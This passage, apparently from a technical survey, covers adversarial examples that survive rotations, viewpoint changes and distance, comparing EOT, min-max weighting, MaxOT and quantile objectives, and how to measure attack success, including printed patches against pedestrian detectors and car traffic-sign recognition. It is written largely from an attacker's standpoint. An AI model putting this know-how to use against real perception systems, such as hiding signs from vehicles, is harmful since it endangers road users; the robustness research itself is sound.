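Each picture was tested under eight horizontal shifts of 4 to 16 pixels. If every shift had the same 6.2% chance of changing Qwen's answer, independently of the others, the answer would have changed at least once for about 40% of pictures. It changed for only 16.8%, and for those pictures it changed under about three of the eight shifts on average. So in these models too, some pictures are more vulnerable to shifts than others.

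The rotation test used only two angles, 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. The angles that fooled the 2017 classifiers were widely scattered, so a finer search would probably cause errors on more pictures than these two angles did.

Larger models were not more stable. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma was more accurate on unaltered pictures than the 4-billion-parameter version (53% versus 47%), but its answers changed more often. At least one of the changes, which also included text written over the picture, affected 38% of pictures for the 2B Qwen model, 48% for the 4B and 40% for the 8B. All eight models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

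In one set of 6,986 rotation trials on Qwen3-VL-2B, 390 answers went from right to wrong and 262 went from wrong to right. About one answer in eight changed, but average accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the corrections offset most of the new errors. A worst-case search for errors counts the 390 new errors and ignores the 262 corrections.

A rotation can also change the correct answer to a question, such as which object is on the left. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a check on 100 pictures from another question set, using changes that leave every object in place. Blur changed 8.0% of answers and JPEG compression changed 7.4%, so at least some of the instability is not caused by altered positions.

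How well a model handles rotation also depends on the kind of picture. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested vision-language models on pictures that were rotated versions of one another. The models did best on photographs and worst on symbolic sketches. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision part seemed to recognise the rotated versions as the same, but the language part lost this information. A test that uses only photographs may therefore overstate how well such a model handles rotated diagrams or unfamiliar symbols.

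Some recent rotation tests measure whether a model can tell that an object has turned and by how much, rather than whether it still recognizes the object. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open models detected a rotation 84% of the time on average, but scored only 37% when asked whether it exceeded 90 degrees, where guessing gives 33%. A model could fail this test and still name the object correctly at every angle, so a low score is not evidence that rotation causes it to misidentify objects.

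Changing the camera's position is harder to test than rotating a flat picture. *PROGRESSLM* (2026), which tests how well models judge how far along a task is, reports that most models do substantially worse when the pictures come from different viewpoints. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined nine widely used vision networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, and found viewpoints at which a small camera movement sharply changes the network's output. Some of these views hide the object's structure, as when a painting is seen from the side. A worst-case search over viewpoints tends to pick such views, so the tester should also have people label the worst views and exclude those in which they can't recognise the object.

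## Optimising a perturbation for its least favourable transformation

EOT often produces a perturbation that works under most transformations but fails under a few. An attacker who can't tolerate those failures has to find and fix them. Doing so combines two methods already described, a search over transformations and gradient steps on the pixels, but the search is now for the transformation under which the *attack* does worst.

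### A search inside an optimisation

Let $L_t(\delta)$ be the attack loss of perturbation $\delta$ under transformation $t$. This is the earlier score $A$ with its sign reversed, so it is high where the attack fails. The max-min perturbation objective then becomes

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\max_{t\in S}\;L_t(\delta).$$

The direct way to solve it is a loop:

1. Search for the transformation with the highest attack loss.
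2. Change the perturbation slightly to lower the loss there.
3. Search again, because the change may have made another transformation the worst.

This loop can keep switching between transformations. Suppose a picture can tilt left or right, and a single number $d$ describes the perturbation. The attack loss is $1+d$ under the left tilt and $1-d$ under the right tilt, so the worst-case loss is lowest at $d=0$. At $d=0.05$, the left tilt has the higher loss, so the attacker takes a step of 0.1 that moves $d$ to $-0.05$. The right tilt then has the higher loss, and the next step moves $d$ back to 0.05. The attack alternates between these two points until the attacker shortens the steps.

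A transformation under which the attack can't succeed causes a different problem. Suppose the set includes a view so distant that a patch covers only a few pixels. A patch that gives the target label a probability of 95% under nine transformations and 2% in the distant view counts as worse than a patch that gives it 3% under all ten. An attacker who follows this objective gives up nine successes to gain one percentage point in a view where the attack still fails. If the patch has no effect on the target label's probability in the distant view, the gradient there is zero and the attack stops improving under all ten transformations.

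### Weights in place of a single worst transformation

Wang and colleagues avoid both extremes by giving every category of transformation a weight. Let $F_i$ be the average attack loss in category $i$ of $K$, and let the weights $w_i$ be non-negative and add up to 1. They solve

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iF_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i-\frac1K\Big)^2.$$

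The inner maximisation puts more weight on categories where the attack is failing, and the second term penalises unequal weights. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst category. When $\gamma$ is very large, the weights become equal and the method reduces to EOT.

For a given perturbation, the best weights are

$$w_i=\frac1K+\frac{F_i-\bar F}{\gamma},$$

where $\bar F$ is the mean of the losses. If this makes a weight negative, it becomes zero and the others shrink by a common amount so that the total stays at 1.

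If three categories have attack losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, the mean loss is 0.6. With $\gamma=2$, the third category gets a weight of $0.33+0.6/2=0.63$, and the first gets $0.33-0.4/2=0.13$.

| $\gamma$ | Weight at loss 0.2 | Weight at loss 0.4 | Weight at loss 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With these losses, any $\gamma$ of 0.8 or less puts all the weight on the third category, so the attacker is solving the pure max-min problem again.

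As long as no weight reaches zero, putting the weights back into the objective gives

$$\bar F+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(F_i-\bar F)^2.$$

The attacker is therefore minimising the average loss plus a charge for differences between categories. In the example with $\gamma=2$, this comes to $0.6+0.14=0.74$.

The weights also stop the jumping in the tilt example. At $d=0.05$ and $\gamma=1$, the left tilt gets a weight of 0.55 and the right tilt 0.45. Their gradients mostly cancel, so a step size of 0.1 moves $d$ only to 0.04, then to 0.032, and so on towards zero.

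They help less when the attack can't succeed under one category of transformation. Suppose the third category's loss can't fall below 1.2, while the attacker brings the other two down to zero. The third category's weight then rises to 0.73 at $\gamma=2$, so most of each update goes towards a loss that can't be reduced any further. At $\gamma=10$ its weight is 0.41. If a category keeps a large weight while its loss stays flat, the attacker should consider removing it from the set or narrowing its range.

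#### Why $\gamma$ depends on the loss

Doubling every loss has the same effect on the weights as halving $\gamma$, so the effect of $\gamma$ depends on the scale of the loss. Wang and colleagues used $\gamma=10$ in their main test of transformations. That value would give nearly equal weights in the example above, but their loss compares logits and keeps falling until a wrong label's logit exceeds the true label's by 50. If a wrong label leads by 10 under five transformations and the true label leads by 2 under a sixth, $\gamma=10$ puts all the weight on the sixth.

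Their algorithm alternates between one gradient step on the perturbation and one on the weights, rather than solving for the best weights each time. In the same test, the step size for the weights was 0.01, so each step closed about a tenth of the remaining gap to the best weights. If the losses stayed fixed and no weight reached zero, 20 steps would close 88% of the initial gap.

They also prove that the method converges at a rate proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ steps, but only to a point where small changes no longer help, which may be far from the best perturbation. The proof assumes that gradients change smoothly, and the networks they attacked don't fully satisfy this assumption.

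### The CIFAR-10 test

Wang and colleagues compared this method with EOT on six versions of each CIFAR-10 image: unaltered, flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, changed in brightness, gamma-corrected (which mostly shifts the mid-tones), and cropped to the central 80% and enlarged again. Both attacks were untargeted, took 20 steps and could change each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale. EOT gave the six versions equal weight.

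| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Average success, EOT | Average success, min-max | Success on all six, EOT | Success on all six, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.36% | 85.05% | 85.65% | 55.88% | 60.03% |
| B | 84.18% | 91.06% | 91.78% | 72.21% | 77.43% |
| C | 64.95% | 87.26% | 88.63% | 56.51% | 63.58% |
| D | 74.89% | 87.65% | 88.97% | 61.13% | 67.49% |

The average success rate hardly changed, while the all-transformations success rate rose by 4 to 7 percentage points, with a mean gain of 5.7 points over the four networks. The 9.39% improvement in the paper's summary is a relative gain, which its tables call "lift". For network A, a rise of 4.15 points from 55.88% is a lift of 7.4%.

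The results for network A show where the gain came from:

| Version of the picture | Success, EOT | Success, min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-corrected | 89.34% | 88.01% |
| Unaltered | 89.20% | 87.86% |
| Changed brightness | 88.48% | 86.48% |
| Flipped vertically | 85.25% | 86.39% |
| Cropped | 79.97% | 83.22% |
| Flipped horizontally | 78.07% | 81.95% |

The min-max attack scored 1 to 2 points lower on each of the three easiest versions and 1 to 4 points higher on the three hardest. This tradeoff is worthwhile for an attacker who needs to succeed on all six.

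Oddly, EOT had the lower *average* success rate on all four networks, even though it maximises an average. This is probably because, as in other untargeted attacks, it can keep increasing the loss on versions that already fool the network. The min-max weights shift effort away from those versions. A limit much lower than 50 might also have helped EOT, but the paper doesn't test one.

The success rates also include errors that the attack didn't cause. Wang and colleagues define success as 100% minus accuracy, and they don't mention excluding pictures that a network mislabels without an attack. Network A mislabels 45% of the original pictures, so about half of the 89% success rate against it on the untransformed version could have occurred without a perturbation. Wang and colleagues also trained the networks without flipped or cropped pictures, so some errors on those versions probably come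 from the transformation itself. These errors raise the rates of both attacks equally, so the comparison between the attacks is more reliable than the absolute rates.

#### Rotation and random transformations

The gain was smaller in two further tests. Adding a clockwise rotation of 30 degrees as a seventh version gave an all-transformations success rate that was on average 4.5 points higher than EOT's. The other test used random transformations. Each flip or brightness change occurred with a probability of 80%, and the crop kept between 60% and 100% of the picture. The average gain in this test was 2.6 points, and for network B the average success rate fell slightly.

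The gain may be smaller partly because each weight applies to a whole category, so the weights can't favour the tightest crop over a mild one, for instance. An attacker who cares about the tightest crop could split the crop category into several narrower ones.

#### When unequal weights pay off

Wang and colleagues applied the same method to two related problems, which help explain when it is worth using. In one, a single perturbation had to fool four digit classifiers at once, so the method weighted networks instead of transformations. With equal weights, two of the networks labelled almost no pictures correctly, but the other two still labelled 41% and 35% correctly. Adjusting the weights cut those figures to 7% and 6% and raised the share of pictures that fooled all four networks from 48% to 90%.

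The gain was large because equal weights had left the difficulty very uneven. There was much less to even out in the transformation test, where EOT left network A with accuracies between 11% and 22% on the six versions. An attacker can run EOT first and compare the success rates across transformations. If they are similar, a max-min method is unlikely to add much.

In the four-network attack, the weight of one difficult network rose to 0.45 early on and then fell to 0.3 once further effort on it helped less. The final weights ranked the networks in the same order as their accuracy under the equally weighted attack, so a tester could also use the weights to identify which transformations are hardest to attack.

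The other problem was to find one perturbation that works on ten different pictures. Against GoogLeNet, a larger network, the min-max attack raised the share of groups in which all ten pictures fooled the network from 0.4% to 2.4%, but its average success rate fell by nearly 14 points, from 59% to 45%. The paper lists the increase in the first measure as a lift of 600%, but the relative gain is 500%. Pure max-min over transformations risks the same poor trade-off, with a small gain in the worst case and a much larger loss on average.

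### MaxOT: searching for several bad transformations

When the transformation is continuous, such as the rotation of an object in space, the attacker has to search for the angles at which the perturbation is least effective instead of weighting a fixed list. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called maxima over transformation (MaxOT).

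The attacks target classifiers for point clouds, the sets of 3D points that a scanner records from an object's surface. The attacker alters the object's mesh, a surface made of small triangles, so that the classifier gives the points a chosen wrong label. A penalty on changes in curvature prevents spikes and dents that a person would notice.

Miao and colleagues do not use the single worst transformation. They write their loss as

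$$\max_{T^*\subset S}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\in T^*}\,L_t(\delta),$$

the average over a set $T^*$ of bad transformations. They chose a set because the loss has many separate peaks, as Engstrom and colleagues had found for images. Taken literally, though, the formula allows $T^*$ to contain only the worst transformation, which would give the highest average. If the size of the set were fixed at ten, the ten worst angles could still all lie within a degree of one another. The variety therefore comes from the search procedure and not from the formula.

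The search adds one transformation at a time:

1. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the transformations tried so far and their losses. For any untried transformation it gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty.
2. Choose the starting point with the highest expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which its loss would exceed the highest loss so far.
3. From there, change the transformation's parameters by gradient steps that raise the attack loss.
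4. Add the final transformation to the set, record all the losses measured on the way, and repeat until the set is full.

The attacker then changes the mesh to lower the average loss over this set. (In the printed algorithm the gradient step has a minus sign, which would lower the attack loss. The text calls the step gradient ascent, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

Step 2 is a form of Bayesian optimisation. Suppose the highest loss so far is 2.0. The model predicts a loss of 1.9 at one angle, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.5 at another, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The expected improvement is about 0.008 at the first angle and 0.20 at the second, so the search starts at the second, where the predicted loss is lower but much less certain. This draws the search towards unexplored regions.

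#### Simulated results

Miao and colleagues attacked three point-cloud classifiers with objects from ModelNet40, a collection of computer models in 40 categories. The table shows targeted success under rotations:

| Classifier | EOT | MaxOT with random starting points | Full MaxOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 76.2% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| PointNet++ | 74.3% | 81.1% | 84.1% |
| DGCNN | 65.7% | 70.3% | 72.4% |

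All three attacks distorted the objects by nearly the same amount, so MaxOT's advantage didn't come from altering them more. MaxOT had roughly seven tenths of its advantage over EOT with random starting points, and the Bayesian search added the rest. An attacker who wants a simpler program could leave out the search and lose only 2 or 3 points.

The paper describes these figures as success under rotations, but doesn't give the number of rotations or state whether an object had to fool the classifier under all of them. If the figures are average success rates, MaxOT did better than EOT on the objective that EOT optimises. The result is less surprising if an object had to succeed under every rotation, because that measure depends on the worst rotations. MaxOT was almost certainly stronger in this setting, but a reader can't tell whether it improved results at a few bad angles or at most angles.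 MaxOT also outperformed EOT when the researchers 3D-printed some of the objects and scanned them.

### A comparison on ImageNet pictures

*Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to 1,000 ImageNet pictures. At each step, the attack rotated the picture by up to 18 degrees, rescaled it by up to 10% and shifted it by up to 15 pixels. One version drew these values at random, as EOT does, while the other chose the values that most weakened the current perturbation.

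The attack was meant to fool classifiers that weren't used to build it, so the experiments measured transfer between classifiers rather than success across views. With all three transformations combined, choosing the least favourable values raised average success from 83.4% to 85.3% on ordinary classifiers and from 37.9% to 40.4% on classifiers trained on adversarial examples.

The gains were small but consistent. Zhang and colleagues tested 60 combinations of transformations, source classifier and target classifier, and the attack's success rate rose in 58 of them. With 1,000 images, a gain of 2 points in any one combination could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to produce so many gains. On the classifier used to build the attack, however, the success rate fell in 11 of 12 cases, in one of them from 95.6% to 92.9%.

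This pattern suggests that the harder transformations stop the perturbation from depending on details of one network. It is only indirect evidence that the perturbation would work from more viewpoints, because nobody measured that here.

### Objectives between the average and the worst case

The penalty $\gamma$ is one way to choose a point between EOT and max-min. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares several others, proposed there and in earlier work for training classifiers. An attacker can use the same formulas by replacing the classifier's loss with the attack loss.

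- The mean of the worst fraction averages the loss over, say, the worst 20% of transformations. In finance its name is conditional value at risk. A fraction of 100% gives EOT, and a very small fraction approaches max-min.
- A quantile is the smallest value that the loss exceeds under no more than a share $\rho$ of transformations. With $\rho=0.1$, the attacker ignores the worst tenth completely and judges the perturbation by the worst of what remains.
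- The power mean is $(\mathbb{E}\,L_t^{\,q})^{1/q}$. It equals the average at $q=1$ and approaches the worst case as $q$ grows. Robey and colleagues credit this version to Rice and colleagues (2021). The losses can't be negative, so it doesn't suit a logit margin.
- The soft maximum is $\frac1k\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{kL_t}$. It approaches the average when $k$ is near zero and the worst case when $k$ is large.

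Two hypothetical perturbations show how much the choice matters. Across ten equally likely transformations, perturbation C has an attack loss of 0.1 under eight, 0.5 under the ninth and 6 under the tenth. Perturbation D has a loss of 0.9 under all ten. The middle column shows C with its tenth loss raised from 6 to 12.

| Objective (lower is better for the attacker) | C | C, tenth loss 12 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
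| Average | 0.73 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Quantile, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Power mean, $q=2$ | 1.91 | 3.80 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 3.25 | 6.25 | 0.90 |
| Soft maximum, $k=1$ | 3.72 | 9.70 | 0.90 |
| Worst case | 6.00 | 12.00 | 0.90 |

C is better on the average and the quantile, and D is better on everything else. When the tenth loss doubles, D also becomes better on the average. Only the quantile stays the same, because the tenth transformation is in the share it ignores. A quantile is therefore the natural choice when the set may contain an impossible transformation and the attacker can accept failing on it.

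Robey and colleagues prefer the quantile for a similar reason. They argue that a few rare events cause most of the drawbacks of training for the worst case, and that $\rho$ is easy to interpret as the share of changes the classifier need not withstand. $q$ and $k$ have no such clear link to robustness. They add that the power mean is hard to compute during training, and that the gradient of the soft maximum becomes unstable when $k$ is large.

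For an attacker, ignoring rare transformations is safe only if the defender can't make them common, for instance with a second camera.

Setting $\rho=1/2$ gives the median loss, which equals the average when the losses are distributed symmetrically. Contrary to their remark, a symmetric distribution of transformations, such as a uniform one, does not guarantee this. For example, if the loss grows with the square of the tilt, from 0 when upright to 1 at the limit in either direction, uniform tilts give an average loss of 0.33 and a median of 0.25.

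#### Using these objectives in an attack

To use the mean of the worst fraction, the attacker can draw 20 transformations and average the gradients of the four with the highest loss. The quantile is harder to optimise because its gradient comes from the one transformation at the threshold and changes abruptly when another replaces it. The mean of the worst fraction is never lower than the quantile for the same fraction, so reducing that mean also limits how high the quantile can be.

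The power mean and soft maximum only reweight the gradients, so they need no ranking. For the losses 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, the power mean with $q=2$ gives weights of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67. These are close to the min-max weights at $\gamma=2$, but the two sets of weights may differ more for other losses.

The evidence for the quantile comes from training classifiers. Robey and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives by six percentage points on CIFAR-10 when a classifier had to withstand 99% of small pixel changes. This doesn't show how well an attack based on the quantile would work under rotations or changes of viewpoint.

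### Computing cost

The search usually determines the cost of these methods. The table again counts each gradient as one extra classifier run, and its numbers of draws and search steps are illustrative:

| Method | Work for one update of the perturbation | Equivalent classifier runs |
|---|---|---|
| EOT | 20 draws with gradients | 40 |
| Min-max weights | 20 draws with gradients, spread over the categories | 40 |
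| Mean of the worst 20% | 20 draws, gradients for the worst 4 | 24 |
| MaxOT | 10 transformations, 10 search steps each, then the update | 220 |
| Max-min by full grid | 775 transformations, gradient for the worst | 776 |

Calculating the min-max weights adds almost no computation, because it takes only a few operations on losses that the attacker already has. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their algorithm. Optimising the mean of the worst fraction can take less computation than EOT because each update uses four gradients instead of twenty, but this also makes the updates noisier.

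MaxOT needs much more computation per update than EOT. Miao and colleagues call it more efficient because it reached a higher success rate in fewer iterations, but each MaxOT iteration includes a search, and they report no running times. In the illustration above, an attacker could give EOT 110 draws per update with the same computation as MaxOT. A fair comparison would allow both methods the same number of classifier runs. Giving EOT more draws might not close the gap, since they don't put more weight on the bad angles.

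An attacker can reduce computation by searching only every ten or twenty updates and keeping the bad transformations from earlier searches in the set. This also prevents some of the jumping, because the objective still includes transformations that were recently the worst. However, the attacker may miss a new angle at which the perturbation is weak for several updates.

The attacker still has to check the finished perturbation at more finely spaced angles than those used during optimisation. Checking a grid of 775 flat rotations and shifts takes about as much computation as four of the MaxOT updates in the table, and it only needs to be done once.

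## Choosing and reporting a success measure

An attacker can optimise a perturbation for one quantity and report another. For example, EOT maximises an average log-probability, but Athalye and colleagues report the share of random views that the classifier assigns the target label. This is reasonable, since few readers can interpret a log-probability, but which of two attacks looks better can depend on the measure.

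### The same two attacks under seven measures

Suppose a tester runs attacks P and Q on 100 pictures at ten equally likely angles. P works on every picture at nine angles and fails on every picture at the tenth. Q works at all ten angles on 80 pictures and at none on the other 20. When either attack fails, the classifier gives the true label.

| Measure | P | Q | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
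| Average success rate | 90% | 80% | P |
| True-class accuracy | 10% | 20% | P |
| Worst-of-3 accuracy | 0.1% | 20% | P |
| 10th percentile across pictures | 90% | 0% | P |
| All-transformations success rate | 0% | 80% | Q |
| Success under all of 3 random angles | 73% | 80% | Q |
| Success at the hardest angle | 0% | 80% | Q |

The average success rate is the share of sampled views in which the attack produces the intended error. True-class accuracy is the share in which the classifier still gives the right label. The two add up to 100% for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack can also produce a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose. In 100 photographs of Athalye and colleagues' printed turtle, the classifier gave the target label, "rifle", in 82, another wrong label in 16 and the correct label in 2. The success rate is therefore 82% if only "rifle" counts as a success and 98%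 if any wrong label does.

Worst-of-k accuracy, which requires a correct label in all $k$ random draws, suits an attacker who can try several views and needs only one to work. The all-transformations success rate is a better fit when a single correct label defeats the attack. Reporting only averages would have hidden most of the benefit of the min-max attack on CIFAR-10.

Both measures depend on how many transformations the tester tries, so a worst-of-$k$ score can't be interpreted without $k$. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the rotation tests scored 61% with one draw and 20% with ten. The number of draws can also reverse a ranking. A classifier that errs on a tenth of the transformations of every picture scores 81% at worst-of-2 and 73% at worst-of-3. One that always errs on a fifth of pictures, and never on the rest, scores 80% on both.

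To find a low quantile, the tester calculates a success rate for each picture or object and sorts the rates. A tenth of them are at or below the 10th percentile. This percentile shows Q's 20 failures, which the average hides. In the earlier example, where 178 object-and-target pairs had a success rate of 91% and 22 had 21%, the mean is 83% but the 10th percentile is 21%. A tester can also take a quantile over transformations, as Robey and colleagues do in training, so testers should report what they ranked.

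A curve of success against angle or distance gives the most detail. P's curve stays at 100% except for one drop to zero, while Q's is flat at 80%. But a curve over one parameter still averages over the others. When Yuan and Zhang photographed printed patches from within a metre, success fell from 63% at angles under 15 degrees to 30% between 15 and 45 degrees and 0.2% beyond 45 degrees. At 1 to 3 metres, the success rates for the same angle ranges were 61%, 49% and 67%. A single curve over angle would have averaged these two patterns and matched neither.

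### mAST: one score for a range of poses

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, proposed a way to compress such curves into one number, mean Attack Success over Transformation (mAST). If $S_c(\phi)$ is the success rate of a patch with target label $c$ at pose $\phi$, then

$$\mathrm{mAST}_\phi=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{\beta-\alpha}\int_\alpha^\beta S_c(\phi)\,d\phi.$$

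The integral averages success over all poses from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, weighted equally, and the sum averages the result over the set of target labels $C$. The score is a success rate from 0 to 1.

They optimised patches against ResNet-50 for 15 target labels: five easy, five middling and five hard. They then varied the pose of a simulated flat patch in three ways. Yaw turns the patch away from the camera, like a door opening. Roll turns it like a steering wheel seen from the driver's seat. The third was distance, in arbitrary units. At each pose they pasted the patch into 320 pictures. The table compares the narrowest and widest ranges of poses used during optimisation:

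| Pose varied | Range in optimisation | mAST, easy targets | mAST, middling | mAST, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 0° only | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yaw | up to 60° either way | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Roll | 0° only | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Roll | any angle | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Distance | 7 only | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance | 4 to 10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Success dropped sharply at about 60 degrees of yaw and reached zero by 70 degrees in almost every case, even for patches optimised at up to 60 degrees. Lennon and colleagues attribute this to foreshortening, which makes a patch turned that far appear as a thin strip.

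The roll results show that a single mean can hide high success at a particular angle. Patches optimised without roll had the lowest mAST in the table, but their success on easy and middling targets was close to 100% when the patch was upright. Allowing roll raised the mean but lowered this peak, as Fendley and colleagues had also found, so an attacker who expects an upright view should choose a patch optimised without roll, despite its lower mAST.

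The average over labels hides just as much. With any roll allowed, the three groups score 0.81, 0.49 and 0.02. Their mean, 0.44, is close only to the middle group's score.

The score also depends on the limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The yaw test covered 180 degrees, presumably 90 either way, so a patch that worked perfectly up to 60 degrees and never beyond would score 0.67. The same patch would score 1 if the test stopped at 60 degrees, so two mAST figures are comparable only if they were measured over the same range.

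Lennon and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only average-case performance and leave the worst case to later work. They tested yaw and roll together on a grid of poses and found that the two hardly affected each other, so separate curves for yaw and roll were informative for these patches. Separate curves for rotation and shift would not have been informative for the otherwise unaltered MNIST digits in the rotation tests, because many of those digits fooled the classifier only when rotated and shifted together.

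### Errors that would have happened anyway

A classifier's error rate without an attack varies widely between pictures. In Athalye and colleagues' test of flat pictures, accuracy on the unaltered versions had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so a single average baseline corrects poorly for individual pictures. Each picture needs its own baseline, measured under the same transformations as its attacked version.

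Yuan and Zhang report "attack gain", the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it, for each band of angles or distances. If a detector misses an untouched sign in 40% of views and a patched one in 70%, the gain is 30 points. The gain can look small at poses where the detector was already doing badly. In this example, if the patch never restores a correct detection, it causes misses in half of the views where the detector had worked. Reporting both failure rates lets readers calculate either figure.

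An untouched object may not be a sufficient control, because any sticker covers part of the object. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* compares optimised patches with a patch of random pixels on pictures of people. Against DETR, a detector that the patches were not optimised for, the random patch lowered average precision from 100 to 78. The three optimised patches lowered it to between 49 and 51, so the random patch had more than two fifths of their effect. Against YOLOv2, which they were optimised for, average precision was 92 with the random patch and 16 to 25 with the optimised ones.

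The paper's physical tests use the same kind of control. A screen in front of a life-sized cardboard figure shows each patch in turn, along with a black image and random noise, while the position and lighting stay fixed. Detection generally weakened with distance even when the screen was black or showed noise, so without these controls an attack would seem to improve as the camera moved back.

For each patch, the paper averages the highest detection score in each frame instead of counting the frames where the patch succeeds, which would depend on an arbitrary threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a patch that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.55 fails, while one that lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45 succeeds. But the average score doesn't show how often the detector missed the person, so the success rate is worth reporting too.

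### What a number of draws can establish

If an attack succeeds in all 100 independent random views, its true success rate is probably high but need not be 100%. An attack with success rate $p$ succeeds in all $n$ views with probability $p^n$. At $p=0.97$ and $n=100$, this is just under 5%, so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is above about 97%. The attack could still fail in up to about 3% of views, and those views could all be clustered around one angle.

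To find a failing region at least once with 95% confidence, when a random draw lands in it with probability $q$, the tester needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

| Probability of the failing region | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the test draws rotations uniformly between −30 and 30 degrees, a region with 1% probability is a band 0.6 degrees wide. At least one of 300 draws will usually land in it, while a grid with 2-degree steps will usually miss it. These odds apply to each object separately, so if 200 objects each have such a region, 300 draws per object will miss it on about ten of them.

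Many published tests use far fewer draws. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. Even 20 successes out of 20 would only show that the rate is above 86%. If two combinations both had a true rate of 80%, their measured rates would differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six. Such a test can show that a patch works well at one distance and badly at another, but not which of two similar angles it works better at.

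Failures much rarer than 0.1% need another approach. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes one, multi-level splitting, in a draft standard on testing neural networks. It concentrates the sampling near failures. In a typical version, the tester draws random transformations, keeps the 10% that come closest to causing an error, draws new ones from the region they occupy, and repeats. After four rounds, the search covers about one ten-thousandth of the original probability. According to the draft, statistical methods of this kind can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. They could also miss isolated failures, which matters for rotations because the loss has many separate peaks.

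### From frames to encounters

As perturbations A and B showed, a success rate per frame doesn't directly give the chance of fooling a system that combines frames. The following table converts the turtle's two rates to ten frames, assuming that the frames are independent:

| What the attack needs | 82% per frame (target label) | 98% per frame (any wrong label) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten frames | 14% | 82% |
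| At least six frames | 98% | over 99.9% |
| At least one frame | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames share nearly the same angle, distance and light, so successes and failures tend to come in runs. The same per-frame average is compatible with an attack that succeeds on all ten frames in anywhere from 0% to 82% of encounters. The rate would be 82%, rather than the 14% expected for independent frames, if all ten frames always succeeded or failed together, and 0% if every encounter included an angle at which the attack fails.

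Correlation between frames also reduces how much information a test provides. With $m$ frames per drive and a correlation $\rho$ between frames of the same drive, $n$ frames carry about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho=0.5$, 300 frames from ten drives of 30 frames each are equivalent to about 19 independent frames. A tester should therefore calculate margins of error from the number of drives.

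How a system combines frames matters too. A tracker, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a detection for less than 3 seconds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that three of four commercial car models kept detections much longer. They showed each car a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still had the detection stored in every trial.

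An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every point of the approach where the car could memorise it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. Let $f_i$ be the per-frame success rate in the $i$-th of $n$ equal stretches of road, $d$ the distance at which the car can normally detect the sign, $v$ its speed and $t$ the time it needs to memorise a detection. The proposed success rates for a whole approach are

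$$\text{hiding}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \text{false sign}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

Here $d/(vt)$ is the number of chances the car has to memorise something. At 10 metres per second, with 30 metres of visibility and one second to memorise, it has three chances. If the success rate is 50% in every stretch, hiding succeeds in $0.5^3=12.5\%$ of approaches and a false sign succeeds in 87.5%.

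Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the hiding formula to three published attacks that they printed and photographed outdoors, each tested on the detector it was designed for:

| Attack | Average per frame, 0 to 30 m | Lowest rate in any 5 m stretch | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. On average, it looks like a moderately good attack, but a car with a long memory would nearly always detect the sign. RP2's lead over FTE also shrinks, from 9 points to about 1.

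These whole-approach rates are calculated, not counted from successful drives. The formula multiplies rates as though the stretches were independent, so it would underestimate the attack's success if successes clustered in the same drives. It may also overestimate success, because it treats 5 metres of road as less than one full chance to memorise the sign. This is why FTE's rate for the whole approach is higher than its rate in its worst stretch. The shortest display in the memory test was one second. If the cars need less time than that, they get more chances, and all three attacks would do worse.

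### Standards and a reporting list

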